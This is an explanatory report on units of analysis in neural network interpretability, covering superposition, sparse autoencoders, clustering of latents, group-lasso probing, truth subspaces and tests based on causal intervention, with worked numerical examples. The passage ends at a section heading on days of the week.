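# Groups and modules as units of analysis in neural networks

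## Single features, groups and modules: the terms and the tests

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, so the network's method is contained in those weights rather than in rules written by hand. To study a network, researchers have to divide it into parts. The usual part is a single neuron or a single direction in the space of the network's internal values, but some researchers treat a group, such as a set of neurons or a bundle of directions, as one unit.

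If several neurons perform a function together, studying each one alone may not reveal it. But there are far more possible groups than neurons, so anyone looking for a group that fits a particular explanation will probably find one, even if the explanation is wrong. Most of the technical work in this area is meant to keep the benefit of studying groups while avoiding these false matches.

### Activations, directions and superposition

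A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activation. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and each layer produces one list per token. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have their neurons in sub-layers called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is an arrow in that space, and it can point along one axis or between several. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in Arabic.

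It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one feature. In language models this is often not so: neurons tend to encode many concepts at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note in their primer on the subject. The standard explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, at the price of some interference. The model squeezes n features through m dimensions and tries to read them out again:

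h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the features' values, each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a vector of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Take three features in two dimensions, with b = 0 and directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. When only the first feature is on, with value 1, the readout is 1, −0.5, −0.5 before the ReLU and 1, 0, 0 after it, which is correct. When the first two are both on with value 1, the result is 0.5, 0.5, 0 instead of 1, 1, 0. Overlap therefore causes little error as long as features are seldom on together, and the toy networks used more superposition as the features became rarer. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts how many features such a network represents. Up to m of them can have perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m but fewer than n must have overlapping directions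 and still leaves some features out.

Neurons can still be useful units of analysis, although superposition is a reason to look for directions that don't line up with single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the learned directions researchers had proposed to replace them. They also found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

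### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

Those learned directions usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation a into a longer code z, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from z:

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dz + c

E and D are matrices that training has to find, and b and c are constants. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent owns one column of D, a direction that the decoder adds in proportion to the latent's value. Training minimises

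‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without this term, the encoder could produce sparse labels that do not preserve the original activation. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which drives most latents to zero on any one input, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for sparsity. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which its value is high.

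This objective does not determine how finely the dictionary divides features. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace one latent from the smaller SAE, which is called feature splitting. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for its digits, its letters and its ASCII characters. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L" in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They detect a split by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the feature from the best k latents, and then from k + 1. If accuracy jumps, the extra latent probably represents part of the same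 feature.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues that dictionary learning splits hierarchies whatever the network does, so splitting does not show that the network lacks a general representation of base64. The loss alone can favour the larger dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

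Absorption is related to splitting but is a worse problem. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and found that it did not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a component of "starts with S". The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent fires than when two do, so training favours this arrangement. The feature is then spread over several latents, and some of their labels do not mention it. This is a reason to regroup latents, but it also makes regrouping harder.

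### Subspaces, sets and modules

"Group" can mean a subspace, a set of separate latents or neurons, or a module of the network, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another.

A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions. For example, two non-parallel directions span a plane. The unit is the whole plane, because any two non-parallel directions in it describe it equally well. Subspaces suit features whose values do not lie along a single line, such as those whose activations trace a curve or surface, called a concept manifold.

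Each latent or neuron in a set has its own value and possibly its own label, and an experimenter can remove one and leave the rest. Calling the set a group means claiming that its members belong together, perhaps because they fire on the same inputs or push the output the same way.

A module is a part of the network itself. Its members may be neurons, or pieces of the weights such as the subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Sun and Guyon (2023) acknowledge in *Modularity in Deep Learning* that modularity has no universally agreed definition. The definitions in use share only the idea that an entity breaks down into sub-entities, which may or may not overlap. For trained networks, the important distinction is between structure and function.

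A structural module is defined by its connections. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes modules with dense connections inside and sparse connections to other modules. Researchers can look for them in the weights without running the network. A functional module does one job, and researchers test for it by removing it and observing the effect. Neuroscientists ask for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B does the reverse.

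Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that small networks with moderately high structural modularity had almost no functional modularity, and that only very sparse connections between the sub-networks ensured specialisation. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports a similar result in deep networks, where forcing the weights into clusters lowered accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles.

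Removing neurons can also fail to reveal a separation between functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They compared the task of responding opposite to a stimulus with the task of reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing sets of neurons gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the activation space and then removing subspaces raised the score to 0.37, and using a more flexible linear map raised it to 0.47. The two tasks shared neurons but had partly separate subspaces. For large vision and language models, their main evidence is that nearest neighbours within a subspace share the right property, such as content or style. This is weaker evidence about function than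 removal provides.

### From similarities to groups

Some methods use predefined groups, such as the group lasso, a regression penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of inputs. Others find the groups, and most of these start with a similarity matrix, which contains one number for each pair of items. For two latents, the number might be the cosine of the angle between their directions or a count of how often they fire together.

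von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the standard route from such a table to groups. Draw a node for each item and link each pair, with the similarity as the weight of the link. (Many methods drop the weak links.) A node's degree is the total weight of its links, and a group's volume is the sum of its members' degrees. A good partition should cut through little weight, but if that is the only aim, the best cut often just separates one node from all the others. The normalised cut corrects for this. For each group, take the weight of the links that leave it and divide by the group's volume, then add up the results:

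Ncut = Σ (weight leaving group i) / (volume of group i)

Suppose there are four nodes a, b, c and d. The links a–b and c–d have weight 1, and the other four links have weight 0.1. Every node has degree 1.2, and any pair has volume 2.4. If the groups are ab and cd, the four weak links cross between them, with total weight 0.4, so the normalised cut is 0.4/2.4 + 0.4/2.4 = 0.33. If the groups are ac and bd, both strong links and two weak ones cross, with total weight 2.2, so the normalised cut is 1.83. Separating a from the other three gives 1.2/1.2 + 1.2/3.6 = 1.33, which is better than ac and bd but far worse than ab and cd.

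These values can also be read as probabilities. If a walker moves from node to node, choosing each link with probability proportional to its weight, it leaves group ab with probability 1/6 at each step, and the same is true of cd. These two probabilities add up to the 0.33. A low normalised cut therefore means that a random walk tends to stay within a group.

With four nodes one can try every partition. With thousands one cannot, because finding the minimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. An exact partition into two groups amounts to a vector with one entry per node, in which only two values may occur, one for each group. Spectral clustering lets the entries be any real numbers, and the problem becomes ordinary linear algebra. Write S for the similarity matrix and G for the diagonal matrix of degrees,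 and find the vectors u that satisfy

(G − S)u = μGu

for the smallest values of μ. In the example the smallest μ is 0, with u = (1, 1, 1, 1), which separates nothing. The next is 0.33, with u = (1, 1, −1, −1), and the signs give ab and cd. Here μ even equals the normalised cut, because the relaxed solution happens to take only two values. On a connected graph that is the exception, as *Certifying Global Optimality of Graph Cuts via Semidefinite Relaxation* (2018) explains. So in practice one takes the first k vectors, uses each node's k entries as its coordinates, and lets k-means, a simple routine for grouping nearby points, do the rest.

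The shortcut is not guaranteed to find a good cut. Von Luxburg gives the example of a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. The best balanced cut severs two links, but unnormalised spectral clustering cuts the ladder lengthwise and severs a number of links that grows with its length. The analyst must also choose k and the similarity measure, and both choices can change the groups.

A worse problem is that the algorithm returns groups whether or not there are any. If all six links in the four-node example have the same weight, every division into two groups has a normalised cut of 1.33. No division is then better than another, but a program that must return two groups will still return two. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* shows that even graphs with links placed at random score high on modularity, here a measure of how far links concentrate inside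 groups. This happens because a graph can be partitioned in so many ways that some partitions will fit the chance pattern of its links. *When are networks truly modular?* therefore recommends comparing a network's score with the scores of random graphs before calling it modular. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) recommends testing for cluster structure before clustering.

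### What a proposed group should pass

One test is compactness. A description in terms of groups should be shorter, in bits, than one in terms of single features. Naming one latent in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so listing eight active latents takes 112. If those eight always fire together, a single name for the group can replace the list. That name takes about 14 bits, plus the bits needed to record once which latents belong to the group. If the latents often fire separately, the saving disappears. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes description length as a measure for evaluating SAEs and uses it to determine when feature splitting is undesirable. The sparsity penalty can't replace this measure because it depends only on the latents that fire, not on how many the dictionary contains.

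A group should also reappear when researchers repeat the training from another random starting point, or seed, which single latents often fail to do. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a latent as reappearing if another SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs; most reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller set in almost none. This instability is milder than what Paulo and Belrose found, but the model was different and the dictionary much smaller.

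The latents in that smaller, unstable set did not recur individually across SAEs, but the subspace they spanned did, which suggests that each SAE learned different axes for the same subspace. This is good evidence that a subspace can be real even when its individual directions are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence for small groups, because the subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and a subspace that large captures roughly 60% of a random direction by chance. Removing the unstable latents also did little damage to reconstruction or to the model's predictions.

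Another test is intervention, by ablation or steering. Ablation removes a part's contribution, usually by setting its values to zero, and records what the output loses. Steering instead raises a latent's value or adds a direction to the activation. Peng and colleagues cite the chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic's researchers had strengthened the matching direction. If a group's label is accurate, both operations should have the effect expected from the label and change little else. With SAEs, replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, recommend adding only the change, so that the new activation is a + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited code.

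A successful edit can mislead, as in a case Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, where an edit changed the model's answer through a route that was dormant until the experimenters opened it. A failed ablation can also mislead, because another part may take over. Testing groups helps with this second problem. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On prompts where the group passed their tests, they switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and measured how far the prediction moved, using KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 without them. Removing any one of the six left it between 0.06 and 0.07,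 so testing the neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

The same experiment shows why a group has to outperform its best single member. Keeping only the strongest neuron lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. That was most of the reduction, though keeping all six was still clearly better. But keeping the strongest neuron and one other lowered it to 0.07, so the remaining four appear unnecessary by this measure.

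The last comparison is with a random group of the same size. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, which allow more than 10²⁶ possible groups of six, and removing many neurons at once may do harm regardless of which ones are chosen. On ordinary prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. The margin was smaller for the method as a whole, whose groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. Comparisons sometimes need to match more than group size. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one because the unstable ones fire less often.

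Such controls are worth insisting on because researchers have often skipped them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built SAEs in which either the directions or the firing patterns were partly random. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. On synthetic data with known features, three of the four SAE designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

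## Choosing neurons and directions for a probe

The oldest way to find which part of a network represents a property is to label the property in text, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and train a probe to predict the label from the network's activations. If a few neurons are enough to predict it accurately, the network may represent the property in those neurons. Statisticians had studied how to choose a small set of predictive variables, a problem they call variable selection, long before anyone applied it to neurons.

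### The lasso and its group versions

A linear probe predicts the label from a weighted sum of the neurons' values. Let X be a table with one row per example and one column per neuron, y the list of labels and β the list of weights. Ordinary regression minimises the squared error alone and usually gives every neuron some weight. The lasso adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights:

½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|βⱼ|

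The effect is easiest to see when the columns of X are uncorrelated and have length 1. Each weight can then be worked out separately. If ordinary regression gives neuron j the weight bⱼ, the lasso moves it towards zero by λ and stops at zero:

βⱼ = sign(bⱼ) · max(|bⱼ| − λ, 0)

With λ = 1, a weight of 1.5 becomes 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 becomes 0. (Probes for yes-or-no labels normally use logistic regression, which takes the same penalties but has no such simple formula.)

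The lasso judges each neuron on its own. Yuan and Lin (2006), in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables*, studied the case where variables come in groups and the analyst wants to keep or drop a whole group. The best-known example is a factor with several levels, which takes several columns to encode. The group lasso penalises the length of each group's list of weights:

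λ Σ √p_g ‖β_g‖

Here β_g lists the weights in group g, p_g is their number, and ‖β_g‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The factor √p_g stops large groups from entering through size alone. For uncorrelated predictors, with threshold t = λ√p_g, the rule is

β_g = max(1 − t/‖b_g‖, 0) · b_g

All the weights in a group shrink by the same proportion, and they reach zero together.

Suppose two groups each contain four uncorrelated neurons. In group A, every neuron has a regression weight of 0.9, so the group's length is √(4 × 0.81) = 1.8. In group B, one neuron has a weight of 1.5 and the other three have weights of 0, so the group's length is 1.5.

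| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Lasso, threshold 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Group lasso, threshold 1.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The two methods make opposite choices because they add the groups in different orders as the threshold falls. The lasso adds B at 1.5 and A only at 0.9, so no threshold makes it keep A without B. The group lasso adds A at 1.8 and B at 1.5. Because the predictors are uncorrelated, a group's squared length measures how much of the variation in the labels it explains, which is 3.24 for A and 2.25 for B. A is therefore the more informative group, even though B contains the best single neuron.

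The group lasso has the opposite weakness: once a group is in, all its members are in. *A Sparse-Group Lasso* (2013) addresses problems where only some groups matter and only some members within them. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso*, had described the same kind of penalty, a blend of the other two:

λ [(1 − ρ) Σ √p_g ‖β_g‖ + ρ Σ|βⱼ|]

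Setting ρ = 1 gives the lasso and ρ = 0 the group lasso. With uncorrelated predictors, one applies the lasso rule to each weight and then the group rule to the results. For a group with weights 1.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the group lasso with threshold 1 returns about 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Applying a lasso step with threshold 0.3 first gives about 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

### Correlated neurons and the choice of groups

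Neurons are usually correlated, which makes their weights depend on one another, so the analyst has to solve for them by iteration. Correlation also makes the selection less reliable. If two neurons have identical values and should have a total weight of 1, the lasso penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, so the objective is the same for both solutions. If the neurons are nearly identical, a little noise determines which solution the lasso picks. A neuron that the lasso leaves out may therefore carry exactly the same information as one that it keeps.

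Adding a penalty on squared weights to the lasso favours splitting a weight between two identical neurons, because 0.5² + 0.5² is smaller than 1². This combination, the elastic net, tends to keep correlated neurons together. The group lasso also favours splitting the weight if both neurons are in the same group, because the group's weight vector has length 0.71 when they share the weight and 1 when they don't. If they are in different groups, it favours the neuron whose group already has larger weights. Adding a weight of 1 to a group that already has a weight of 2 raises the group's length by only 0.24, whereas adding it to a group with no other weights raises the length by 1.

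The analyst also has to supply the groups, because the penalty can't be written down without them. If two members of A are instead grouped with B's strong neuron and a zero, and the other two with the remaining zeros, the lengths of the two groups become 1.97 and 1.27. At a threshold of 1.6, the group lasso now keeps half of A and drops the other half, although the data have not changed. In the usual applications, the groups come from outside the data. *Exact block-wise optimization in group lasso and sparse group lasso for linear regression* (2010) gives the example of a gene variant of which a person has zero, one or two copies. A language model's neurons come with no such grouping. An analyst could use layers as groups, or clusters found beforehand, but the probe's result then depends on that choice.

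The architecture does supply the groups when the task is to choose a neural network's inputs. An input drops out only if all the weights leaving it are zero, and the ordinary lasso does not push them to zero together. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, treat the weights leaving each input as a group and fit the network twice. The first fit can use the group lasso. In the second, they divide each group's penalty by a power of the length of that group's weight vector in the first fit. If that power is 1, a length of 0.01 multiplies the penalty by 100 and a length of 2 halves it. As the data accumulate, the penalty therefore grows for irrelevant inputs but not for relevant ones.

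They proved that this adaptive group lasso is consistent, meaning that the probability of selecting exactly the right inputs approaches 1 as the sample grows. The proof covered networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation function. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extended it to deep networks with smooth activation functions of a kind that excludes ReLU. The proof was difficult because many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit, leaves the function unchanged. Their proof shows that the first fit approaches the set of equivalent solutions in which irrelevant inputs have no weight, though it need not converge to any one of them. They knew of no such guarantee for the plain group lasso, and they cite evidence that its selection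 can be inconsistent.

The theorem assumes that a network with the fitted architecture generated the data, and that no input is an exact function of the others. Neurons can come close to breaking the second condition. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream, so the same position in neighbouring layers often holds nearly the same number. Near-copies don't violate the condition, but the theorem does not establish how much data it takes to tell them apart.

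### Which neurons predict a linguistic property

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by the weights of an elastic-net probe. They studied BERT and three other language models on tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. "Neuron" here means one number in a layer's output, a looser sense than the MLP neurons described earlier. A tagging probe has a separate set of weights for each tag. They sorted each set by absolute value, took the top neurons that together made up a small share of that tag's total weight, and raised the share until the list of neurons was long enough.

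Durrani and colleagues checked the ranking by setting all but 20% of the neurons to zero and running the trained probe again. For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, accuracy was 96% with every neuron, 90% with the top fifth, 28% with a random fifth and 17% with the bottom fifth. For a harder task, tagging each word with its syntactic role, accuracy was 75% with the top fifth, only slightly higher than the 71% with a random fifth.

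They then retrained the probe on growing sets of top neurons. About 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons came within half a point of the full accuracy on parts of speech, and 1,500 did so on syntactic roles. They also tested whether the probe was just memorising words, using a control task that gives each word a random tag. The difference between real and control accuracy rose from 14 points with all neurons to 32 points with the 400, because the probe can memorise less with fewer neurons.

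The ranking doesn't necessarily give the best set of a given size. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, state the problem directly. Among all sets C of k neurons, find the one that maximises

Σ log p(label | values of the neurons in C)

where the sum runs over the examples. BERT's output has 768 numbers, so there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible sets, and an exact search would need a separately trained probe for each candidate. Greedy search adds one neuron at a time, always the one that helps most. It still means training 768 probes for the first neuron, 767 for the second and more than 37,000 for a set of 50.

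Greedy search can also miss the best set. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, the first neuron holds the label plus a large random number, and the second holds just that random number. Alone, the second neuron can't predict the label and the first predicts it poorly, but subtracting the second from the first gives the label exactly. If a third neuron holds the label plus moderate noise, greedy search picks it first and so can't end up with the best pair.

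Instead of training a new probe for each set of neurons, Stańczak and colleagues train a single probe to work with any set. At each training step they draw random sets of neurons, set the others to zero and adjust the probe to predict the label from the neurons that remain. They also train the distribution from which they draw the sets, with a term in the objective that keeps it spread out. Greedy search can then use the same probe at every step. They tested the method on multilingual BERT with 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, and scored it by the fraction of the uncertainty about the label that the probe removed. On random sets of 50 neurons, the better of their two versions averaged 0.18. An ordinary linear probe, trained on all the neurons and then given 50, scored −0.18, which is worse than guessing from the frequencies of the labels.

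This affects how to read the ablations by Durrani and colleagues. Their 28% for a random fifth of BERT's neurons came from a probe trained on the full set. Some of the loss may have occurred because the probe's inputs were unlike those it was trained on, rather than because the neurons lacked information. The shared probe also scores lower than probes retrained for each set. On six properties for which Stańczak and colleagues could retrain for every set, retraining raised the score for 50 random neurons from 0.21 to 0.36. The gap nearly vanished at 500 neurons, so it is largest for the small sets that interest researchers most.

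Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by retraining the probe on the random neurons as well. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences and made corrupted copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes on six language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, to distinguish the ordinary sentences from the corrupted ones. The probes generalized to tests that linguists had written. On pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, the Gemma-2-9B probe identified the correct sentence 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's sentence probabilities.

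To find out how concentrated this information is, Wang and colleagues joined the outputs of all layers and trained a lasso probe, adjusting the penalty until only 0.01% to 0.5% of the neurons had nonzero weight. They then trained new probes, without the lasso penalty, on those neurons and on 30 random sets of the same size. The probes did better with the lasso's neurons than with the random sets, and the gap widened as the sets shrank. At 0.01%, or about ten neurons, the selected neurons still worked well. But the random sets also performed well above chance, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the information is spread over most layers.

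Both findings make sense if grammaticality lies along a direction that crosses many axes. Almost any handful of neurons then picks up part of the signal, and the lasso finds a handful that picks up more. It does not follow that the model stores grammaticality in ten neurons. With so many near-copies between layers, a different sample of sentences might produce a different ten. Wang and colleagues also did not remove the neurons from the model, so the experiment shows where a probe can read the property and leaves open whether the model uses those neurons. (The methods that group neurons without any labels come later in the report.)

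### Sparse probing with SAE latents

If features lie along directions that don't align with single neurons, a probe might do better with SAE latents than with neurons. If the SAE has found the right directions, the probe could use one or two latents instead of hundreds of neurons. Having fewer weights to fit should help most when labels are scarce or wrong.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They ranked the latents by the difference between their average values in the two classes, kept the top k and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared the results with those of standard classifiers trained directly on the activations. They tested ordinary conditions as well as scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test examples that differed from the training examples.

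SAE probes performed best on some datasets, as one method among several will by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether having SAE probes available would help a practitioner. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, once from the standard methods alone and once with SAE probes included. Adding SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. The latents did reveal some spurious patterns and poor labels in the datasets, but simple methods without an SAE could also find these.

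This is evidence against using SAE latents as ready-made units for probing, but it is weaker evidence about groups of latents. Picking the top k by class difference treats each latent separately, so two latents that respond to the same examples can take two of the k places, and feature splitting makes this likely. Another approach is to add group penalties when training the dictionary, which the section on vision models covers.

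### A two-dimensional subspace for truth

A single direction appears not to be enough for some properties. Several researchers had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such probes could fail on negated statements. A probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" did not reliably work on sentences like "Paris is not in France".

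Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. In their account, truth affects the activation along two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then approximately

a = m + τg + τp·s

where m is the average activation for the topic, g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose sign depends on negation. In affirmative statements, true and false differ along g + s. In negated ones they differ along g − s. A probe that has learned g + s from affirmative statements scores negated ones by the product of the two, which for perpendicular g and s is ‖g‖² − ‖s‖². If s is as long as g, the probe is useless on negations, and if s is longer, the probe gets them backwards.

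A probe trained on both kinds of statement can isolate g. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Their classifier separated simple true and false statements with about 94% accuracy.

Later work narrowed the claim of universality. Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that truth probes generalized between short conversations ending in a lie but did poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. The plane therefore seems to describe short factual statements well, but two dimensions may not be enough elsewhere.

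### Learning a subspace by intervention

All the methods so far look for parts that predict a label. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from a hypothesis about the variables that the network computes. It then looks for a subspace where replacing the contents changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used the example of a model whose task was to determine whether a price lies between two limits. A natural hypothesis has two true-or-false variables, one for "above the lower limit" and one for "below the upper limit".

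To test the first variable, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs. In the base input the price is between the limits, so the answer is yes. In the source input the price is too low. The experimenter then replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the candidate subspace with the matching part of the source activation:

a_new = a_base + P(a_source − a_base)

P is the matrix that projects onto the subspace. If the subspace encodes "above the lower limit", the model should now answer no. The search starts with an arbitrary subspace of a chosen dimension. Gradient descent over many pairs of inputs then adjusts the subspace so that the model's answers match the hypothesis as often as possible. The score is the share of matches on new pairs. Wu and colleagues reported that Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, solved the task with these two variables.

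Exchanging whole neurons is the special case in which the subspace is aligned with the neuron axes. The general search can also find variables spread across several neurons, and it provides causal evidence, which a probe does not. But gradient descent over all possible subspaces can find one that produces the intended effect even if the network does not normally use it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) turned that worry into a precise objection, which a network with three hidden values can illustrate. For an input x, let h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and let the output be 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, and the information travels through h₃ alone. The value h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Changing h₂ would strongly affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so it is dormant.

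We now exchange the contents of the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with x = 0 as the base and x = 1 as the source. The two activations differ by (1, 0, 1). The part of that difference along the chosen direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the new activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the source's output, although the exchange did not change h₃. Exchanging h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves the output unchanged. The pair therefore also passes the earlier test that a group should outperform its best single member, even though it is the wrong pair.

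Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A direction in an MLP layer seemed to control the choice of name. When they removed the component of this direction that the next weights ignore, which corresponds to h₁ in the example, the direction lost most of its effect on the choice. A direction the network uses should keep its effect after this removal, so the removal is a useful check on any subspace found by intervention.

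In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it can include intuitive and desirable explanations, even ones that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply gives a reason not to dismiss every subspace that fails the test. But the three-value network still shows that a perfect score can come from the wrong pathway, so a high score from distributed alignment search needs supporting evidence about how the information reaches the output without the intervention.

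### Association scores and intervention effects

Most researchers still choose latents by association and then use them for interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how far the two differ. Let F be the model's log-probability of the correct answer and Δ the change that an intervention makes to the activation. For small changes, the average effect is

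α = average of Δ · ∇F

where ∇F lists how quickly F responds to each number in the activation. One backward pass through the model per prompt is enough to compute it. Guo and colleagues compared α with the effect that a linear probe would lead one to expect, which is the probe's coefficient multiplied by the size of the change.

The effect a probe predicts can differ completely from the true effect of an intervention. Suppose an activation has two coordinates that are always equal, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe trained on the first finds a perfect relation and predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the true effect is zero. More generally, ordinary prompts provide evidence about the model's response only along directions in which their activations vary. Guo and colleagues proved that when an intervention leaves those directions, no statistic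 of the activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of its effect. This is also why association could not have revealed the dormant value in the three-value network.

They tested latents in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital and simple addition. For latents chosen by a standard importance score, the typical α was only 3 to 5% of the probe's coefficient. They also removed latents one at a time. When a removal had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

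The probe's success rate was well below half, in large part because it read only the last token of each prompt. Many of the latents never fire there, so the probe predicted no effect for them, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe was systematically backwards. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of these zero predictions but still overstated the effects.

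The difference also changes which group of latents a researcher would choose. Guo and colleagues used each method to select up to ten latents per task, then removed them together on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They also had a larger average effect than the sets chosen by importance score in three of the four models. Some advantage was to be expected, since the gradient approximates the quantity the test measures. A large effect doesn't show that the latents match their label, because removing them might damage something else the answer needs.

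The gradient accurately predicted the effects of steering up to about the highest value that each latent reached on real prompts, but at five times that value it failed for most latents. It also scores a group as the sum of its members' separate effects, so it cannot account for members that compensate for one another, as the six neurons behind "an" do.

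## Days of the week and other features that need more than one direction

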